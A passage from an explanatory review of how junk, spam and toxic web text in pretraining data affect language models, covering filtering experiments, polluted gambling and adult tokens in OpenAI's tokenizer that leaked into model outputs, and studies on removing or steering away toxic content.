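A model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits without junk in its training data, but as few as 5 million with it. More training recovered much of the loss. But even with 1,000 exposures, which took 80 times as much training as the junk-free comparison, the model stored less than it would have without junk.

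The simple remedy was to put a special token at the start of every useful biography. The token contained no information about the person, and nobody told the model what it meant, but the model learned to prioritize remembering the text that followed it. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that starting every page with its source's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, would have the same effect. This would be easy because a crawl records each page's address. But they tested one token that perfectly separated useful text from junk, and real domain names do so less well. For example, a casino page that intruders had added to a medical site would also start with the medical site's name.

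The junk in this experiment was unusually hard to handle because it consisted of facts that the model could not guess, in the same format as the useful facts. Only the marker distinguished the two. Allen-Zhu and Li compare such facts to the serial numbers of random products. A mass-produced shop catalogue with thousands of model numbers is fairly similar, while a website menu is more like the repetitive junk in the last row. That junk did no harm, which agrees with Hernandez and colleagues' results for tiny samples repeated very often.

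### Random noise costs little

Random noise, at the other extreme, contains nothing to learn. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) added random tokens to OpenWebText, a corpus of 8 billion tokens, and trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They made about 100 of the random tokens more frequent than the rest, as in real garbled text.

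Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when 5% of the training data was noise, and by about 1% when 20% was. But on Wikipedia text and arXiv research papers, models trained with noise did slightly better than the model trained without it. The models' loss on the noise itself fell very slowly, so they had barely begun to learn it.

Ru and colleagues explain this with a proof that assumes clean text never begins like noise. A model can then make poor predictions after gibberish without affecting its predictions after ordinary sentences. This assumption is reasonable for garbled characters, but not for spam mixed into ordinary text, as on the news page in mC4.

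A small rise in loss doesn't guarantee an equally small effect on other tasks. Ru and colleagues tested their models on four text-classification tasks, with a simple classifier on top. Average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. When they added 5% noise from a narrow range of tokens, loss rose less than with 5% of the broader noise, but accuracy fell to 69.8%. The drop vanished with a slightly more complex classifier, so it is weak evidence of lasting harm.

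### When no filter beats every filter

Mohri and colleagues asked whether filtering is necessary at all if computing power is plentiful. Most comparisons of filters give each model a fixed amount of training. They instead looked for the best result that each dataset could produce:

L*(D) = the lowest loss over all model sizes M and numbers of training steps N

They could not do this for all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples from DCLM's pool of pre-2023 Common Crawl text. They applied each filter in the retention table to the smallest sample, which had 670 million tokens. They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the raw sample and the five filtered versions, repeating the text many times. They compared the models by their average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and the machine-written Cosmopedia. All three are fairly clean, so a model gained no advantage from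 having learned to predict spam.

The smallest model did better with the rule-based filters no matter how long it was trained. At 330 million parameters and above, the raw sample eventually beat all five filtered versions, and it did so sooner in larger models. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw text had the lowest loss, 3.37. It predicted English better than the models trained on filtered text, even though nearly three quarters of the raw text had failed the English filter.

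The filtered versions contained very little text. DCLM-Baseline's 2.1% of the sample is about 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens. A large enough model still did better when trained on the raw sample. This makes the result more convincing, though it is still a result about scarce data.

They then deliberately added two kinds of junk: strings of made-up words, each three to eight random letters long, and additional web pages with their words in random order. In the most extreme test, they added eight times as much shuffled text as original text, so only a ninth of the mixture was intact.

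The 15-million-parameter model did worse with either kind of junk. The smaller amounts of shuffled text helped the 330-million-parameter models, and those models overtook the one trained on the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The model with the eightfold addition had not overtaken it after 100 billion, although its loss was still falling. Adding made-up words mostly gave slightly worse results than the original sample, and the gap shrank as models grew. Shuffled pages probably help because they still show which words appear together. A model can learn that "France", "capital" and "Paris" are related by reading them in any order.

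Shuffled text did hurt the models' performance at the start of a document, because before the first word nothing indicates whether the text will be shuffled. The model trained on twice as much shuffled text as original text lost its advantage there.

### How much computing power this would take

Mohri and colleagues tested whether the result holds for larger collections by increasing the sample to as much as 10 billion tokens and the models to 7 billion parameters. They compared the raw text only with the RefinedWeb version, and measured how long a model had to train on the raw text to beat the best result from the filtered text.

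With the 670-million-token sample, the model with 1 billion parameters needed only one pass through the raw text to beat the filtered version. It needed about three passes with 2 billion tokens and about ten with 10 billion. A larger sample leaves more text after filtering, which makes the filtered version harder to beat. A model with 80 million parameters could beat it with the smallest sample but not with the largest.

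Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to project the computing power needed for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens. They estimated training compute as 6 × M × N, where M is the number of parameters and N is the number of training tokens. One projection assumed 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assumed four passes through the pool. Both gave about 10³⁰ operations. They put the largest training runs to date at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 1/2,000 of the projected amount, and cited a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

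The number is less certain than the agreement between the two projections suggests. At 10³⁰ operations, four passes through the pool would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters, while 600 tokens per parameter would mean about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 passes. These are very different training runs, and both require extending a trend from 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large. The projection also doesn't estimate when raw text would beat DCLM-Baseline, the stricter filter. It mainly suggests that unfiltered training would become the better choice only with far more computing power than is available today.

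### Why a large model can absorb junk

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a model with enough capacity can handle junk in components that don't interfere with the rest. They prove a version of this for a much simpler kind of model, one that multiplies its input by a matrix. The matrix has a limited rank r, which is the number of independent patterns it can represent. The data comes from several tasks whose inputs do not overlap, so the model can always tell which task it faces. The lowest possible error is then:

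error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + unavoidable noise

The values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the strength of each pattern in the data, in descending order. If three patterns have strengths 3, 2 and 1, a model of rank 3 captures all of them and adds no error. A model of rank 2 misses the weakest and adds an error of 1² = 1. A model of rank 1 misses the two weakest and adds 2² + 1² = 5.

A task's strength depends partly on how often it occurs, so a small model may use its limited capacity on common junk and lose a rarer, useful pattern, while a large model has room for both. This is only an analogy for a language model, but it fits the experiments well.

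It also shows why the kind of junk matters. The proof requires inputs that clearly belong to one task or another, which is similar to the assumption Ru and colleagues made about noise. Random letters meet this condition, but Allen-Zhu and Li's junk biographies met it only after a marker set the useful biographies apart, and the marker removed most of the damage. Junk seems to do the least harm when a model has spare capacity and can recognise the junk from its context.

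### False statements and other limits

False text can do harm however large the model is. If enough pages say that the capital of France is Copenhagen, Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn exactly that. They derive a condition for when a filter helps in such cases. Let c be the share of relevant pages that are correct, k₁ the share of correct pages that the filter keeps, and k₀ the share of wrong pages it keeps. In their simplified model, the filter lowers the loss on the right answer by:

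gain = −log(c + (1 − c) × k₀/k₁)

If half the pages are correct and the filter keeps 50% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the gain is −log(0.6), or about 0.51. If 90% of the pages are already correct, the same filter gains only 0.08. A filter does harm if it keeps wrong pages more often than correct ones, which could happen if its classifier scores confident, well-written pages with false claims higher than clumsily written pages that are correct.

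Mohri and colleagues argue that misleading text is rare in Common Crawl. They searched it for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. The ratios in the other three subjects were similar or better. But spammers have little financial reason to lie about astronomy, and the study did not check topics where they do, such as miracle cures, loans or product reviews.

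The sampling also removed almost all duplicate pages. The 670-million-token sample is about 1/360,000 of the pool, so a page with 100,000 copies in the pool would appear in it less than once on average. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates play little part in their experiments, but they don't expect duplicates to change the conclusion. Hernandez and colleagues' results on repeated text are a reason for more caution.

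The pool also predates most machine-written web text. The models had no post-training, and apart from loss, they were tested only on three simple question-answering benchmarks, where the results were noisier but showed roughly the same trends. So the study is not a reason to stop filtering out gambling slogans or toxic text, which could affect what a model writes or endorses without raising its loss.

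### Filtering pays off when text is plentiful

In *DataComp-LM*, filtering helped at every model size tested, from 412 million to 7 billion parameters, which may seem to conflict with the case for no filter. The rankings of filters were also stable across sizes, and scores at 2.8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.98 with those at 7 billion.

The difference is how much text the models had available. In *DataComp-LM*, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens from a pool of 1.64 trillion. That is only 1.8% of the pool, about what the strictest filter keeps, so the model could train on good text with little or no repetition. The larger tests kept the same proportions. In Mohri and colleagues' smallest experiment, a model of similar size had either 670 million raw tokens or the 87 million that passed the RefinedWeb rules. It soon exhausted the filtered text, and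 training on new text of mixed quality then helped more than repeating the good pages.

Nait Saada and colleagues deliberately avoided repetition, so they also studied the situation in which strict filters do best. The comparison by Li and colleagues suggests less strict filtering for small pools, where combining the output of several extractors helped most. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work on models of images and text, which similarly concluded that the right strictness depends on the computing budget.

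Allen-Zhu and Li's models were small and had to store more facts than they had room for, which probably explains why junk hurt them more. Longer training reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 1.3, which agrees with the later finding that junk mainly slows learning. But some loss remained, and the extra training steps cost developers money.

The choice of threshold therefore depends on how many times the model will go through the remaining text. Repetition tends to harm larger models more, so they need either more text or a looser filter. English has so much web text that a filter can keep 2% and still leave trillions of tokens. For a language with a thousandth as much text, the same filter would leave a few billion, so a developer would probably do better to remove only the clearest junk.

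## Gambling and pornography phrases in tokenizers and model output

Quality filters determine which pages a model trains on, but they don't change the tokens it reads and writes. A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, uses a fixed vocabulary that developers build from a sample of text before pretraining. OpenAI's vocabulary has hundreds of polluted tokens, which stand for spam phrases such as the name of a gambling site. In 2026, some of these tokens appeared in its models' answers.

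### How a slogan becomes one token

Suppose a tiny sample contains 大发快三, the name of a lottery game, ten times, 大家 ("everyone") six times and 发展 ("development") five times, each on its own line. Byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in each round, and here a tie goes to the pair that comes first:

| Round | Pair merged | Occurrences | Lottery name after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
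| 1 | 大 + 发 | 10 | 大发 / 快 / 三 |
| 2 | 大发 + 快 | 10 | 大发快 / 三 |
| 3 | 大发快 + 三 | 10 | 大发快三 |
| 4 | 大 + 家 | 6 | 大发快三 |

After three rounds of merging, the lottery name is a single token, while "everyone" is still split. Real tokenizers start from bytes, and a Chinese character normally takes three bytes, so they need extra rounds to assemble each character. Merged pieces stay in the vocabulary, including fragments such as 大发快 that mean nothing by themselves.

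Long tokens are the best place to look for spam because long strings seldom recur exactly unless someone has copied them. Tokenizers usually split text at spaces and never merge across them, which keeps an English phrase like "online casino" from becoming a single token. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a token can contain a whole slogan. An English vocabulary without obvious spam is therefore weak evidence that the tokenizer's training sample was clean.

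### 773 polluted tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI introduced a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens with GPT-4o in May 2024. A month later, *Large Language Model Tokenizer Bias* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced the model's invented answers in Chinese and Korean to its tokenizer. Later OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, use the same vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues had 12 native speakers label the tokenizer's Chinese tokens. A token counted as polluted if its content was undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. Many spam phrases look harmless. For example, 青青草 ("green grass") is the name of a pornographic app. The labellers therefore searched Google for any token they were unsure about. If at least three of the top five results were pornography or gambling, they labelled the token accordingly.

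Among tokens with more than two Chinese characters, 773 were classified as polluted. Of these, 459 referred to gambling, 219 to adult content, 47 to online video and 14 to unofficial online games, and 34 were odd. The definition is broad enough that the video group includes 在线观看 ("watch online"), which legitimate sites also use.

The count is more reliable than the percentage. In the August 2025 version of the paper, the 773 tokens are 46.6% of about 1,660 long Chinese tokens. The conference version by Zhang and colleagues gives "more than 23%" in its abstract and over 3,500 long tokens in its text, but its results table still has 46.6%. The lower figure probably includes two-character tokens, since 912 of the 3,920 Chinese tokens in the full labelled set, or 23.3%, are polluted.

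The other eight vocabularies in the study had far fewer polluted long tokens, including 118 in BLOOM's, 48 in Qwen's and 17 in DeepSeek's. A fine-tuned language model labelled the tokens, using search results as context, and made some obvious mistakes. The DeepSeek tokens on its list include 性疾病 ("sexual disease"), and the one Gemma token means "of game". A developer who deleted every token on such a list would remove health terms along with the spam, much as word blocklists remove health pages along with spam pages.

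GPT-4's vocabulary had no polluted tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training text may have been cleaner. But *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article about spam in ChatGPT from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, says that this older vocabulary split common Chinese phrases into single characters. A vocabulary with few long Chinese tokens can contain few polluted ones, even if the training text is full of spam.

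### Tokens that a model can't repeat

A language model receives each token as a number, not as characters, so it has to learn what the number stands for from the training text. If a phrase is common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the training text, the model learns very little about its token. This kind of under-training is a common cause of glitch tokens, the name researchers give to tokens that set off strange output.

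Zhang and colleagues asked ten OpenAI models to repeat and explain polluted and normal Chinese tokens. They checked repetition by exact match, and another language model judged the explanations. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Repeats normal | Repeats polluted | Explains normal | Explains polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (old vocabulary) | 100 | 100 | 86.1 | 72.2 |
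| GPT-4o | 96.0 | 54.2 | 88.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.1 | 60.3 | 81.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7 | 51.7 | 90.2 | 46.2 |
| o3-mini | 89.6 | 33.1 | 89.0 | 30.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo is a useful comparison because its tokenizer splits the same phrases into several familiar tokens. It repeated all of them, so the phrases themselves aren't hard to copy. But it explained them less well than normal phrases, which suggests that their obscurity is partly why the other models had trouble explaining them.

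Glitch tokens don't have to come from spam. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes a token spelled " Nameeee" that the DeepSeek models incorrectly interpreted as emoji or a mathematical expression.

### Estimating pollution from a token's rank

Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's training text, but its vocabulary is public. Byte-pair encoding numbers its tokens in the order it creates them, so a low number, or ID, usually means a frequent token. Zhang and colleagues used this to estimate a token's frequency F from its ID i:

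F(i) ≈ A / iᵇ

If b is 1, a token with twice the ID is half as frequent. To find A and b, the researchers trained tokenizers on open corpora and counted how often each token occurred. The points scatter widely around a line, so they fitted a median and upper and lower bounds that enclose nearly all the points.

The bounds usually carried over from one corpus to another. At least 96% of the polluted tokens fell within bounds derived from a different corpus, except when the corpus was Dolma, when 60–69% did. This test only checks whether the true frequency lies within the bounds, so it gives little information about how close the median estimate is to that frequency.

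The multilingual corpus mC4, which includes the gambling-filled news page, allows a better check because the researchers could count the phrases in it directly. They estimated that polluted tokens made up 3.13% of its Chinese text, nearly 1.5 times the true share of 2.14%. Both figures cover only the phrases themselves, so the share of pages that contain them could be much larger.

For GPT-4o, they chose the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress, whose token has the ID 185,946. The formula puts it at 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They then measured how much of the text on related Common Crawl pages consists of the name, which works out at about 0.017%, and divided:

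0.000085% / 0.017% = 0.5%

So about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text would come from pages related to her. To test this estimate, they mixed such pages into the Pile, an open corpus, at that rate and trained a new tokenizer. Her name received the ID 181,497, close to its ID in GPT-4o's tokenizer, and clearly higher or lower rates gave a worse match. But the test used 0.5% of the whole Pile, which is mostly English, while the estimate is a share of Chinese text only.

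The paper's result that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好 ("hello") is doubtful. The greeting's token ID is 188,633, so the formula gives the two almost the same frequency. The 2.6 figure seems to come from weighting tokens by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two. If so, the name takes up more of the text than the greeting but occurs about as often.

Even with better fitting, the vocabulary reflects only the sample that OpenAI used for its tokenizer, which may not be the text it used to train the model. 爱范儿 argues that OpenAI cleaned its data between the two steps, which would explain why the models handle some tokens in their own vocabulary so poorly. If so, the 0.5% describes text that was mostly absent from the model's training data.

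### Which spam phrases the models recognise

The public weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models offer some evidence about what remained in the training text. They include an embedding for every token, which is a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. In September 2025, an independent study measured the vector length (norm) of each embedding. Among tokens that aren't plain Latin text, many of the longest embeddings belonged to Chinese gambling and adult phrases, along with scraps of Abkhaz, Armenian and Thai. This is puzzling because training normally shrinks the embeddings of unused tokens, and the study did not settle why these were long.

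The study then tested three versions of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models on about 50 of the Chinese tokens, asking four times for each token's translation and language. Claude 4, which served as a control, always answered correctly. GPT-5 got 18 of the 49 tokens in the published table right every time and 19 wrong every time. For 11 of the tokens, none of the five models ever gave a correct translation.

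All five models recognised the phrase for "watch explicit videos free" in at least half of their attempts and consistently recognised the name of a Chinese military website. Since a model can't infer a token's meaning from its characters, a correct translation is good evidence that the phrase occurred in the training data. The models did not recognise most of the phrases built on 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day").

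The recognised phrases also tended to have more search hits on GitHub, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.448 on a scale from −1 to 1. GitHub hosts both spam repositories and lists of banned phrases for content moderation, so a model may have learned an adult phrase from a blocklist. The hits may also only reflect how common a phrase is on the web as a whole. Recognising a phrase therefore doesn't show that the corpus included pages from adult websites.

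### Lottery phrases in tool calls

A tool call is a structured message in which a model names a function and its inputs so that other software can run the function. From early 2026, developers using OpenAI's models reported Chinese lottery and adult phrases in or beside these messages.

In one of the earliest dated cases, from 23 January, a developer describes a telephone assistant for medical practices in *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens*. GPT-5.2 wrote a valid command to store a caller's number and then added 乐盈, a gambling term. The developer had set the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most probable token at each step, so the term probably didn't come from random sampling.

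Coding tools had the same problem. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported that OpenAI's coding program Codex had written such phrases into a file. Another user in the thread posted a log from GPT-5.3-Codex, dated 20 February. After finishing a question in Japanese, the model continued with a row of symbols, an Armenian word, a lottery phrase and the text of a command that should have gone to a tool. This user saw the fault only in long sessions, and not at all when running the same task on the previous Codex model.

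*Is ChatGPT hacked?* describes a GPT-5.2 chat model that repeated a function's name between gambling phrases until a developer restarted the server. The system prompt was clean and web search was off. The problem stopped after the developer removed two settings, one of which limited tool calls to zero. That limit would conflict with a request to use a tool, but the fault was rare, so one developer's failure to reproduce it is weak evidence that the settings caused it.

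GPT-5.4 behaved similarly. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes it producing lottery phrases instead of a working call to update a customer's insurance details. In *Agent says transitions calls aloud and speaks Chinese instead of transitioning*, a post on the forum of the voice-agent company Retell, rodrigo.christiansen reported that an agent read such text aloud to callers. Retell's staff inspected sample calls and found none of the phrases in their own code, so they attributed them to the model, though they had not yet extracted its raw output.

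These are complaints from people who ran into the problem, so they can't show how common it was. One user in *GPT-5.2 occasionally fails to produce valid tool call* reported failures in 6% of messages, but that figure covers malformed calls of every kind, and only one of the examples contains an adult phrase.

### Later models

The problem continued after GPT-5.4. A developer who used GPT-5.6 Luna to extract food ingredients found junk just before the closing quotation mark of text fields, as described in *Responses API + Structured Outputs (gpt-5.6-luna)*. The junk included lottery phrases, Japanese, Hebrew and fragments of what looked like the model's reasoning. Of some 55 test runs, around four (about 7%) had severe faults, and about half had milder ones, such as a stray space in the same place.

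In August 2026, ordinary ChatGPT users began to see gambling and adult phrases at the end of automatically generated conversation titles. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI's support staff had acknowledged earlier complaints on 25 July and expected a future model update to fix the problem. By early October, the site had the impression that spam had nearly disappeared from answers and become rarer in titles, but it gave no count. *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) still describes such a phrase in a notification that month, and notes that nobody had established a common cause for the reports.

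### What caused the leaks

The logs are fairly good evidence that the phrases came from the vocabulary. Separate developers using different software saw the same short phrases. Two entries from the embedding study's table, 东臣 and 平台总代理 ("platform general agent"), also appear in the GPT-5.2 chat log, and a Thai phrase about an oath of allegiance appears in both that study and the Codex output. None of the five models in the study could translate 东臣. The output also looks like single tokens strung together, unlike the complete advertisements that earlier models had memorized. Such a phrase in a model's output is therefore poor evidence that the training corpus was full of spam.

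The vocabulary alone doesn't explain when the leaks happen. GPT-4.1 uses the same vocabulary, and the developer of the medical assistant never saw the leaks with that model, although Retell's staff mention that their customer did. Something else must raise the probability of tokens that the model would normally almost never choose.

The closest thing to an official explanation concerns an earlier fault. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, written with OpenAI's Codex team, Tibo (2025) attributed answers that switched language mid-sentence to a bug in constrained sampling, which blocks tokens that would break a required format, for example by omitting a bracket. The bug led the model into sequences unlike its training data and affected under 0.25% of sessions. The team's example switched to Korean and contained no gambling phrases, and a fix was due within days, so the same bug can't simply account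 for the 2026 leaks.

The developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna suspected a related fault, in which the software wrongly blocks tokens that combine a question mark with a closing quotation mark. If the model gives such a token a probability of 0.97, blocking it scales the remaining 0.03 up to 1, so a junk token's probability rises from 0.003 to 0.1. This would explain why the junk appeared at the end of text fields. The same requests had produced no junk through OpenAI's older interface, which seemed to support the theory, but another user then reported the problem there too. The theory also doesn't fit the medical assistant well, because its commands appear to have been ordinary text that no format rule constrained.

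爱范儿 guesses instead that the model writing the titles sometimes fails to stop. It would then have to generate another token after the title is complete, and would output one of the many barely trained spam tokens. One title about the happiness of Sisyphus ended with 娱乐主管 ("entertainment manager"), a gambling term loosely related to the subject. The guess also fits the Codex log, in which the Japanese question was already complete. But the site based it on a handful of titles and doesn't know which model writes them.

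Other explanations have less evidence. Some users suspected hidden advertising or a hack, and one blamed polluted fine-tuning data. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, where scheduled tasks ended with lottery or adult terms, a user offered the hypothesis that repeatedly summarising a long conversation makes the fault more likely. OpenAI could test most of these ideas by recording the token probabilities at the step where a leak begins. Users' logs don't contain these probabilities.

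### Checking a tokenizer

Polluted tokens are best dealt with before pretraining, because a model's embeddings are tied to its vocabulary and replacing the vocabulary means retraining. Developers should train the tokenizer on text that has already been extracted, deduplicated and filtered for spam, ideally a sample of the final corpus. Anyone who reuses an existing vocabulary should inspect it first.

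People checking a tokenizer's vocabulary can start with the longest tokens in each script. They need to know the language and look up phrases that sound innocent. In languages that put spaces between words, long usernames, web addresses and run-together words are also worth checking. Labelling GPT-4o's Chinese tokens took each person a little over six hours, a small effort compared with a training run.

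A developer should also count how often each token occurs in the final corpus and drop tokens that almost never occur. Dropping a token is much safer than deleting a page, because no text is lost. The tokenizer can still represent the phrase in smaller pieces, using slightly more tokens. Keeping the text matters for small languages, whose rare words can also be glitch tokens. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word for "people". The developer must still keep any short token that the tokenizer needs to build a useful longer one.

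After training, a repetition test finds tokens that the counts missed. A program prompts the model to repeat a string and nothing else, then checks for an exact match. It should first confirm that the tokenizer turns the string into the single token under test. It should also test ordinary tokens for comparison, since even GPT-4o failed on 4% of those. With access to the weights, a developer can also look for unusual embeddings, but the gpt-oss results show that searching only for short ones could miss the spam.

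If the model can't be retrained, its operator can set the probability of known polluted tokens to zero. The model can still spell out a lottery's name from smaller tokens when a user asks about it. Blocking the tokens removes the slogans but doesn't fix whatever causes the model to produce them, so Hebrew or Thai fragments may appear instead.

Customers who only have access to the output can filter it. The developer using GPT-5.6 Luna trimmed stray spaces and punctuation, and rejected any answer containing a script that his application never needs, such as Chinese or Cyrillic. He had to allow Greek because "μg" is common in nutrition text. A rejected answer requires a second call, and the method would not work for an application that writes Chinese.

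## What adult, toxic and trivial text does to a model's conduct and values

A change in a model's conduct or values is harder to notice than a lottery slogan in its answer, because the text still reads normally. The model may insult people more often, comply with more harmful requests or choose differently in a moral dilemma. Researchers have looked for such changes by training models with and without toxic posts, trivial tweets, and text about how an AI should behave. These experiments include adult advertising only as part of a broader set of harmful text.

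### How much harmful text web corpora contain

In 2021, Luccioni and Viviano examined about 81 gigabytes of Common Crawl and estimated that 2–6% of pages contained hate speech and about 2% contained sexually explicit content, as cited in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025).

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) separates pages that promote harm, which it calls toxic, from pages that merely discuss it, which it calls topical. A pornographic site is toxic, while an article about how pornography affects relationships is topical. The researchers had GPT-4o label three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and report that 2.1–4.1% of the text in web corpora is toxic and 3.4–10.6% is topical. A filter that removes every page on a harmful subject would therefore probably delete more discussion than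 promotion.

The toxic category also includes health disinformation, guides to fraud and instructions for self-harm, so the share of adult advertising must be smaller than the toxic share. The labels are also imperfect. On 491 pages labelled by experts, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. Up to a third of those test pages were toxic, but toxic pages are much rarer in a crawl, so a larger share of the pages flagged there could be mistakes.

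Like spam, toxic text can make up a larger share of tokens than of pages. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that highly toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as the average document. At that length, if 3% of pages were toxic, they would hold 7.5% of the text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a safety classifier on 500 billion tokens from the corpus behind Olmo 3, and the documents it rated as harmful held 5.5% of those tokens. The developers of Olmo 3 had already applied a blocklist of web addresses, which fits the remark in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) that toxic text remains after filtering by address and word lists.

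Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed a filtered version of FineWeb2 in four languages so that they could search whole corpora instead of samples. Terms from a dictionary of slurs and insults averaged 5,900 to 7,600 matches each in German, French and Italian. These counts don't measure toxicity. The top results for a rude German phrase meaning "shut up" included a satirical wiki, a shop selling a mug printed with the phrase, and a jumble of search phrases on a domain with a pornographic name. In an English corpus, a search for an insult aimed at transgender people also returned an investment firm called Transtrend.

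### Removing toxic text before training

Mendu and colleagues collected 10,376 passages from several language models and judged 26.7% of them harmful. To find out how much of this harmful text is due to the training data, researchers have to compare models that differ only in that data.

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each from scratch on different versions of C4 and the Pile. For some versions, they scored every document with Perspective, a service that detects profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity, and dropped those above a threshold. For others, they dropped the least toxic documents or filtered documents with the quality classifier from Google's PaLM model.

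The more toxic text they removed, the less toxic text the models wrote. But the models also became worse at recognising toxic text, a skill that content moderation needs. Dropping the least toxic documents gave the best recognition on every test. The filters also affected how well the models answered questions unrelated to toxicity:

| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in question answering |
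|---|---|---|
| Most toxic, lenient threshold | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic, stricter threshold | 76% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality, lenient threshold | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, stricter threshold | 73% | +1.2% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that toxicity filtering may have hurt question answering simply because it left less text. The loss of text can't be the whole explanation, since the stricter quality filter removed slightly more text than the stricter toxicity filter and still improved question answering. Toxic text is also often well written. The Pile's books contain far more profanity and sex than its other sources, and they score highly on the quality classifier.

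Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering made their models' output more toxic. Dropping the highest-quality text did the same, so the cause is unclear. They could not afford to repeat their training runs, so chance may also have contributed.

The evidence for a drop in toxic output has a weakness, because researchers used Perspective both to choose which text to remove and to score the models' output. A model trained on text that Perspective rates as harmless will probably write more text that Perspective rates as harmless, including harmful text that it misses. Perspective detected only 51% of the toxic pages in Mendu and colleagues' expert-labelled set.

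### Keeping toxic text and suppressing it later

Developers can also try to reduce toxicity after pretraining. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the paper behind a widely used test of toxic output, found that further training to reduce toxicity made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but some prompts could still bring out toxic text.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed leaving toxic text in the training data so that the model learns a clear concept of toxicity, which developers can then suppress. Their argument starts from how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal numbers, and a model has more concepts than independent directions, so some directions overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as:

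Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Suppose the directions for toxicity and for medical terms have a dot product of 0.8. Subtracting one unit of the toxicity direction then also removes 0.8 units of the medical concept, so suppressing insults could damage answers about health.

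Li and colleagues trained models with four internal dimensions on artificial sequences with 12 features. Twelve directions in four dimensions must overlap, and the largest overlap can't be lower than √(8/44), or about 0.43. Rare features overlapped more than the others, and the difference shrank as they became more common in the training data. A filtered corpus contains little toxic text, so a model trained on it may have a poorly separated concept of toxicity.

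They then trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 fixed, raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and trained each version twice. More 4chan made the untreated models more toxic, but also better at recognising toxicity. A moderate amount also improved general knowledge scores.

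Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head to tell toxic from harmless text. With 25% 4chan, the classifiers were only 0.7 to 1.2 points more accurate on average, but more of the heads reached high accuracy. The number of accurate heads matters because the suppression method changes only the 30 most accurate heads, shifting their output away from toxicity while the model writes. Toxicity kept rising with the share of 4chan when the models were not steered this way, but with steering it fell at first and then rose, so a moderate share worked best. Li and colleagues say that 25% is far too much for real use.

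Both experiments found that toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity and makes an untreated model more toxic. They differ in what happens after pretraining. Removing toxic text makes more sense if a model will run without steering or safety training, or if its developer publishes the weights. Altemir Marinas and colleagues note that filtering a model's output doesn't protect people from an open-weight model, because users run it themselves. Those users could also switch off steering. A developer who controls the model in use, or wants it to moderate content, has more reason to keep some toxic text.

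To get the benefit that Li and colleagues found, a developer also has to identify the unwanted concept and suppress it. A developer who leaves casino advertising in the data but never trains or steers the model against promoting casinos gets a more polluted model without that benefit.

### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial social media posts make a model worse. They took four finished chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on tweets from 2021–2023. They defined junk in two ways:

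- **Engagement.** Junk tweets have fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Control tweets have more than 100 tokens and no such reactions.
- **Content.** GPT-4o-mini labelled tweets as junk if they contained, for example, conspiracy theories, clickbait, boasting or spam-like promotion. Control tweets are ones it labelled high-quality. Human judges agreed with 76% of its labels.

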